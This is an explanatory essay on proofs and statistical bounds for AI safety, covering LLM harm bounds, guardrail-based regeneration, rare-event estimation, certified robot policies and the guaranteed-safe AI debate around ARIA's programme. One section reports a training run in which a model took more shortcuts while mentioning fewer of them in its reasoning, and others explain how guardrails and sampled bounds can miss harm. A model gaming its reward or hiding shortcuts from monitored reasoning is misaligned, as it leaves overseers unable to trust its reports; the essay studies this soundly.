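The possible replies to a given prompt form a tree. Each branch adds a token, and a reply's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search this tree for harmful replies. They assume that once a partial reply is harmful, nothing added later can make it harmless. When the search reaches a harmful partial reply, it adds that partial reply's probability to a running total and doesn't explore its continuations. The total includes only harmful replies and counts each at most once, so it can't exceed the true chance of harm, no matter when the search stops.

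The tree is far too large to search completely, so the order of the search matters. Nazeri and colleagues take 64 harmful and 64 harmless example replies and compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two sets. The search favours branches whose activations point in that direction and whose probability isn't too low. If the direction is a poor guide to harm, the search finds less harm, but the bound remains valid.

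In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, with 1,000 generated tokens allowed in total. At ordinary sampling settings, the search proved that the chance of a harmful reply was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary random sampling gave an upper bound of 5.2% at 95% confidence. The true chance could therefore be anywhere from about one in 2.4 million to one in 19. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a similar prompt, the range was from 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 0.26.

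The upper bounds are so high partly because 1,000 tokens is only enough for about 70 short replies from Llama and a dozen from Phi-4. More samples would lower them, but a tree search would help very little, because it would have to find complete harmless replies, and each one lowers the bound only by its own probability. A 128-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about one in 700,000. A harmful branch, by contrast, may count as harmful after a few tokens, along with every reply that continues from it.

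So the proved half of the result can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but not that it is safe. This is still useful. In one experiment, the search found a rare opening token after which the model gave a harmful answer, which random sampling would almost never have revealed. Nazeri and colleagues suggest training the model on the replies found this way. But in most of their tests, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so a refusal that mentioned one would also have counted.

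### What 1,000 clean replies show

Upper bounds for a distribution of prompts come from sampling. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts independently from a fixed source, collects one reply to each and finds no harmful ones. If the average chance of harm is p, a clean result has probability (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The bound is therefore about 0.3%, which would still allow three million harmful replies in a billion uses. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't show that. As a rule of thumb, n clean replies give a bound of 3/n, so a bound of one in a billion requires about three billion clean replies, and a person or program has to check every one.

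The calculation also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Suppose one kind of request makes up 0.01% of the test source and always leads to a harmful reply. A sample of 1,000 prompts would miss it about 90% of the time. If the user population changes and such requests grow to 5% of the total, at least 5% of replies will be harmful, about 17 times the bound. An attacker who discovers this kind of request can send only that, making every reply harmful. In both cases, the bound is still correct for the original source of prompts, but it doesn't apply to the new ones.

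Reporting only the best of many results overstates safety, as it did for image classifiers chosen by their test scores. A model whose true rate of harm is 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a developer tests 20 such models, each on a new sample, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

### A guardrail that revises the reply

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines a statistical bound with a way to make replies safer. A guardrail model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, checks the reply each time the main model completes a claim, roughly a sentence. If the guardrail flags the claim, the system deletes it and generates another. If the system gets stuck, it perturbs the model's stored internal values to get more varied text.

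Kang and colleagues define the risk of a reply as 1 minus the guardrail's probability that the reply is safe. To get the bound, they measure the average risk on a calibration set of prompts and add an allowance for sampling error. If every calibration reply has zero risk, their formula reduces to the calculation above, so 1,000 prompts give a bound of 0.3%. If the average risk is 5%, the bound is just under 7%.

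The theorem states that a reply's risk is below the bound with high probability, but the proof shows this only for the average risk. Suppose 90% of replies have a risk of 0 and 10% have a risk of 1. With a large calibration set, the bound approaches 10%. One reply in ten then exceeds the bound, but at 95% confidence the theorem allows at most one in twenty. The proof supports only the conclusion that, with 95% confidence, the average risk over prompts from the same source is below the bound.

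Contrary to another of the paper's theorems, deleting and regenerating flagged claims does not give the same distribution as generating whole replies and keeping only the safe ones. For example, a model might open half its replies with sentence A and half with sentence B, both of which are safe. If only 10% of the continuations after A are safe, but all of those after B are, then 9% of the safe whole replies open with A. C-SafeGen never regenerates an opening that the guardrail has approved, so half of its replies open with A, far more than the theorem implies. This error doesn't affect the risk bound, which is calculated from the system's actual outputs on the calibration set.

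Kang and colleagues tested C-SafeGen on two sets of harmful requests with adversarial text added, using Llama 3.1 models and two guardrails, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma. C-SafeGen had the lowest average risk of the six methods they compared. In a separate test, average risk stayed below 10% under settings certified for that level. The faster version of C-SafeGen took under five seconds per reply, compared with over 40 seconds for generating ten replies and picking the safest. They acknowledge that new kinds of user request or attack may invalidate the guarantee after deployment.

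### When a learned judge defines harm

In C-SafeGen, the same guardrail steers the replies and measures their risk, so a low measured risk may mean either that the replies are safe or that the guardrail misses the harms they contain.

Suppose a model gives harmful replies 10% of the time, and a simplified guardrail catches 80% of them and never flags a harmless reply. Out of 100 replies, it approves 90 harmless ones and 2 harmful ones. If the system regenerates every reply that the guardrail rejects, about 2.2% of the final replies are harmful, even though the guardrail has approved every final reply. A calibration set of 1,000 final replies would give a valid bound of 0.3% on the share that the guardrail flags, but the true rate of harmful replies would be about seven times that bound.

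Regeneration removes the harmful replies the guardrail can detect and keeps the rest, so the guardrail's miss rate on ordinary text doesn't show how often approved replies are harmful. It is better to have people label a random sample of the approved replies. If they find no harm in 1,000 replies, the developer can bound the rate of harm, as people judge it, at 0.3%. The number of replies people can read then limits the sample size, and they may need expert knowledge to recognise harm in subjects such as biology or computer security.

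A learned judge is therefore part of the specification, like the learned image generators and the keyword judge described earlier, and a separate test has to measure how well its output matches actual harm. A classifier's mistakes are harder to notice than those of a list of phrases.

Even a perfect judge of finished replies may not meet the assumptions of these methods. Kang and colleagues, like Nazeri and colleagues, assume that later text can't make a harmful passage harmless. A reply that states a dangerous medical myth and then explains why it is false violates that assumption.

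### Training on the estimate

A developer who wants to use VALID's bound as a training target can't change it by training L, because L doesn't appear in the bound. Training L can only change how many useful replies the system accepts. Lowering k would tighten the bound, but the system would then decline more often, and a system that never answered would score perfectly on this measure.

Training a model to improve a sampled bound such as C-SafeGen's would teach it to score well with the guardrail on the calibration prompts. Those prompts would no longer be an independent test, because training used them to set the weights. Drawing a new calibration set after training restores the statistical guarantee but does not correct the guardrail's mistakes. If harmful replies that the guardrail misses are easier to write than harmless ones, training will tend to produce those harmful replies.

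Sampling also gives training no signal when failures are so rare that the sample contains none. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs with far fewer samples than direct sampling needs. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial sources of text in which every token was drawn independently. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token as the most likely next one. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about four billion inputs, then kept events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

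Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distorted source where failures are more common and corrects for the distortion. If an input is 1,000 times as likely in the distorted source, a failure on it counts as one thousandth of a failure. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need to find any failures. It splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes the parts are independent. It then combines each of n samples of one part with each of n samples of the other, so 65,536 samples of each give over four billion combinations. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the decomposition, and both beat ordinary sampling.

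Wu and Hilton propose using gradient descent to lower such an estimate. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training and has the same weakness, since the estimate is zero if the search finds no failures. The decomposition could in principle reduce failures that no search can find. Wu and Hilton compare this with SHA-256, a standard hash function. Finding an input that produces a given SHA-256 output is infeasible, but you can estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random.

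Neither method gives an upper bound, so training could lower the estimate without lowering the true probability. Suppose a failure happens only when both parts of the activations are extreme, and each is extreme once in 1,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the probability of failure is one in a million. If they always become extreme together, it is one in 1,000, but a method that assumes independence still estimates one in a million. The decomposition avoids simple correlations like this by construction, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other in more complicated ways, and training on the estimate would reward such dependence.

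Wu and Hilton did not train a model on their estimates, so this risk is untested. Their events are also much simpler than the harms developers worry about, which usually involve long replies or actions. They suggest extending the method by using another model to define an event, for example by asking GPT-4 whether some code contains bugs. GPT-4's mistakes would then become part of the specification. A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), searches trained transformers' activations for rare events more adaptively. It presents its method as a diagnostic tool, not a defence, and notes that related work with guarantees covers only networks with random weights.

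### Penalising what a model writes about its shortcuts

A case at Google shows how a trained score can improve while the behaviour gets worse. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well on a task without doing it properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. But features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

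Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, although the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison.

The penalty came with no proof or statistical guarantee, and adding one would not have helped. At any point in the run, a developer could have sampled new tasks and computed a valid upper bound on how often the reasoning mentions a shortcut. That bound would have fallen during training even as the model took more shortcuts, because it mentioned fewer of them.

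## Can a guarantee cover what an AI system does in the world?

The bounds in earlier sections concern what a network outputs, such as a label or a reply. Harm depends on what happens next, so a guarantee against harm also needs a mathematical description of how those outputs affect the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building such guarantees from three parts:

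- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs change its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

The result may be a proof for every case or a proved upper limit on the probability of violating the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate that would converge on such a limit with unlimited computation. Such an estimate is much weaker because nobody knows how far it is from the limit when the computation stops.

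Norm-ball certification has the same three parts in a very simple form:

| Part | Norm-ball certification | A system that acts in the world |
|---|---|---|
| World model | An attacker changes the input by at most ε, once | Machines, weather and people respond to each action, and the next input depends on the response |
| Specification | The label stays the same | Nobody comes to harm, or some measurable substitute for that |
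| Verifier | Bounds one pass through one network | Bounds many steps of the system and its surroundings together |

Errors in the world model add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy proved safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, this bound is only 37% after 1,000 steps. Keeping it at 99% would require an ε of about one in 100,000.

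Part of the verification may get easier, because the verifier doesn't have to analyse the AI system itself. A large model can propose an action together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a small program can check the proof before the action is taken. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further, calling provable safety the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AGI (AI with general, human-level abilities).

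### A robot arm whose camera moves

In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used certified training to limit the behaviour of a simulated robot arm controlled by a visuomotor policy, a network that turns camera images into movement commands. Fixed cameras drift slightly as mountings shift and parts heat up, and the researchers wanted to know how much this drift can change the commands.

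The part of the network that processes images has many layers, so bounds on the whole network would be too loose. Huang and colleagues froze that part and compressed its 1,024 outputs to 32 numbers. They applied certified training only to the small ReLU network that turns those numbers, the arm's position and the task into commands for the next ten time steps.

To choose the input region, they moved the simulated camera by up to 1 degree and 1 millimetre along each axis and recorded how far the 32 numbers moved. In about 95% of the states they tested, none moved by more than 0.240, so they put a box of that half-width around the 32 numbers. DeepZ, the method that encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, then gave a region containing every command that any point in the box could produce. The training loss was:

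loss = imitation loss + λ × max(0, width − target)

The imitation loss measures how closely the policy copies demonstrations. The width is half the extent of the proved region along its widest coordinate, relative to the size of the normal command. The weight λ rises while the width is above its target and falls once the width is below it.

The guarantee at deployment comes from sampling. The researchers took 200 starting positions and drew one random camera shift for each. They recorded the largest change in any motion command, excluding the gripper, over 16 states per starting position. They reported the 199th smallest of the 200 results as the radius. A new result drawn the same way is equally likely to take any of the 201 possible ranks, so it stays within the radius with probability at least 199/201, or about 99%.

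The table shows results for one task, putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. The ranges cover three training runs.

| Training | 99% radius (median) | Proved half-width | Largest change an attack found in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.191 | 321–691 | 0.62–0.76 |
| Penalty for inconsistent commands across views | 0.201 | 371–693 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Adversarial training on the same box | 0.138 | 171–506 | 0.26–0.45 |
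| Certified training | 0.111 | 1.7–3.3 | 0.10–0.19 |

Certified training roughly halved the radius compared with imitation alone, and 99% to 100% of 100 new starting positions stayed within it. The arm still completed the task in 86% to 88% of new trials with the camera in its original position and 92% to 98% with it shifted. Adversarial training achieved much of this reduction, but one of its three runs fell below the required 85% success rate.

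The proved region shrank about two hundredfold but is still too wide to be useful. Commands in this simulator normally run from −1 to 1, so a region extending 1.7 or more to either side excludes few or no commands. The proof also applies only when the 32 numbers stay inside the box, which they did for 76% to 100% of the test positions, depending on the run. So the bound worked well as a training signal, but only the statistical guarantee is usable.

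That guarantee covers random camera shifts from the tested range, but not the worst shift in that range. It limits how much a command differs from the one the policy would have given with the camera in its original position, which may itself be wrong. Huang and colleagues held the robot and scene fixed while they moved the camera, so the radius doesn't show where the arm ends up after many slightly altered commands.

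A policy can also reduce its radius by responding less to its camera images. A robot that never moved would have a radius of zero. In a separate test on ten tasks, Huang and colleagues compared certified training with training only on randomly altered images. Certified training roughly halved the radius on the median task, but the success rate with the camera in place fell on six of the ten. On the task with the largest reduction in radius, about fivefold, success fell from 78% to 48%. A developer therefore has to report the success rate along with the radius, much as a certified detection rate has to be reported with a false-alarm rate.

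### Adding a model of the physical world

Katz and colleagues proved that a prototype network for aircraft collision avoidance always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. This proof covers only the network's inputs and outputs. Proving that two aircraft will stay apart also requires a physical model, with equations for how they move and limits on how pilots respond.

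Take an invented case in which two aircraft at the same height will meet in t seconds, and a controller tells one pilot to climb. The world model assumes that the pilot starts climbing within 5 seconds and gains at least 25 feet per second, and that the other aircraft rises or falls by at most v feet per second. The specification requires 400 feet between them when they meet. The smallest possible gap is:

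gap ≥ 25(t − 5) − vt

If the other aircraft stays level, v is 0 and a warning 21 seconds ahead is enough. The proof covers every permitted reaction time and climb rate, so nobody has to predict the flight exactly. But the proof no longer applies if the pilot takes 12 seconds to react, and the gap may then be only 225 feet.

A more cautious model covers more flights but makes the controller less useful. If v can be as high as 15, the warning has to come 52.5 seconds ahead, which causes many more unnecessary climbs. If v can reach 25, no warning time is long enough.

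The same calculation can limit the risk from an unverified controller. In a design called black-box simplex, the unverified controller flies only while a simple, verified backup could still recover. Here the backup is the climb, so with v at most 15, a neural network could fly until the aircraft were 52.5 seconds from meeting. The verifier has to check only that the aircraft could still climb in time after the next steps, which is much easier than predicting the whole flight. The guarantee still assumes that the sensors correctly measure the time left before the aircraft meet.

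### Can the model be good enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, so any guarantee will concern a rough approximation of a system's behaviour over a short period. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson adds that a strong proof would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, and that these are unavailable for most serious threats.

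Ammann answers that a model has to be sound but need not be exact. If the model predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, the guarantee requires only that the temperature does stay below 50, however imprecise that prediction is. The aircraft example works this way and does not require complete measurements of the starting conditions. The system can also compare its observations with the model at runtime and switch to a backup if they don't match.

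This answers Dickson's point about exactness, but someone still has to show that the limits in the model are true. Ammann's example of a workable simplification is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that uses three extra springs to model the bat's soft rubber. The robot beats most people, but Ammann concedes that the simplification has no certified error bound. The example therefore suggests that a rough model can be useful, but it doesn't show that a sound one is achievable.

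Using machine learning to build the model doesn't remove the difficulty. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a learned model may predict accurately and still leave out what a safety argument needs. For example, a model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer needs to know how safety changes when visibility drops, and when the original assumptions fail. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise rank a trained black-box simulator low among world models and prefer ones that experts have fully audited.

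Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that dividing the problem into three parts leaves the difficulty unsolved, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather examine the threats directly. He also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights to verify, but this matters less if the verifier checks proposed actions instead of the model.

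Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where others can inspect them. That is an advantage, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. Ammann also accepts that the method suits only fields that people understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

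Hatfield-Dodds responded in the comments that advocates cite closed, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI to argue that it is important. The complaint is fair. A verified power grid would be harder for a hostile AI system to attack, and this is Ammann's main case for narrow applications. But it wouldn't limit what a general-purpose model does elsewhere.

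He also bet on this question in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), staking $10,000 against an advocate's $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would have verified a design for an unpickable mechanical lock and made at least three copies. If someone does, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it.

### Two specifications for a DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser, which makes DNA to order, is a test case for both objections. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, and he estimated that such a proof was about a thousand years of microbiology away. Omohundro answered, in a comment on Ammann's reply, that they meant something narrower. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a proof would show that the machine can't make anything else.

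Checking whether a sequence is on a list takes a few lines of code. The world model has to cover the machine's software, and its electronics if attackers can reach them. Dickson's objection has little force against the software but does apply to the hardware, since buyers can't easily tell whether the machine they received matches the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would add physical devices that someone has to trust.

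Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to the list. The board might approve a harmful sequence, or someone might join permitted fragments into a forbidden whole. Biologists would also need approval for every new sequence. But people can inspect and correct a list, so the difficulty is at least more manageable there.

One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples does involve proving that a sequence is harmless, using a system that verifies whether its risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. For viruses, Ammann proposes a cautious substitute, which compares every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells and approves the virus only if none could help it enter. Ammann notes that this would reject some useful gene therapies. It would also miss toxins that need no virus, although Dalrymple and colleagues' specification covers toxic substances. Ammann concedes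 that the wider plan is beyond current capabilities, so both critics are right about this specification.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) set out the original aim of building a "gatekeeper" AI that would assess the consequences of another AI system's actions and keep that system within agreed limits. ARIA planned to demonstrate such a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field.

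In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised thesis published in May, reports that ARIA moved £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme ends in 2027.

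The first applications of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme will be in cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA will not go ahead with a planned second round of funding for physical systems, but first-round projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. In the new funding call, some teams build and verify security-critical components and others try to break them. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each "Blue Team", with a proposal deadline of 31 October 2026.

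Software is a sensible place to start because it needs a relatively simple world model and there is a precedent. In an earlier US programme, formally verified components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by security experts. ARIA says it shifted to software because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not because of any failure to model physical systems. But the programme will now produce less evidence on whether Dickson is right about the physical world.

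### What cheap proof changes

The verifier's work is becoming much easier. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the proof was formalized in Lean a day after the models found it. Early in 2025, Ammann cited as evidence of progress that AI provers had gone from solving 26% to 63% of a set of competition problems within a year.

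Software should benefit most from better AI provers, because human labour has been the main obstacle to verifying large programs. For neural networks, the obstacle is often computation, and there may be no short proof of robustness to find. Better provers could still help by inventing better verification algorithms or finding structure that people have missed.

A guarantee could also extend over time if an AI system finds a property that each step preserves. Suppose a controller halves an error x at every step, and outside disturbances then add at most 0.1 in either direction. If x is between −1 and 1, it will be between −0.6 and 0.6 after the next step. This proves that an error that starts between −1 and 1 stays in that range, however long the controller runs. Finding such a property for a real power grid may be very hard, but checking it can be much easier, so the search can be left to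 an untrusted AI system. The proof still depends on the disturbances never exceeding 0.1.

Dalrymple expects proof checking to provide training feedback that is much harder to exploit than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is true for the property being proved, but someone still has to specify the right property. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing a sorting program and proving that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification. The developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input.

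Most software and physical systems have no agreed statement of what should be proved, whereas mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the local smoothing conjecture long before anyone proved it. Ammann therefore expects that as proof becomes abundant, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and ARIA is funding tools to help people write and audit them.

AI systems can also help with this by suggesting specifications and looking for unwanted behaviour that those specifications allow. If an AI system produced the empty-list program, the developer would see the mistake at once. But with a specification for a power grid or a DNA synthesiser, even an expert who saw the unwanted behaviour might not recognise it as dangerous.
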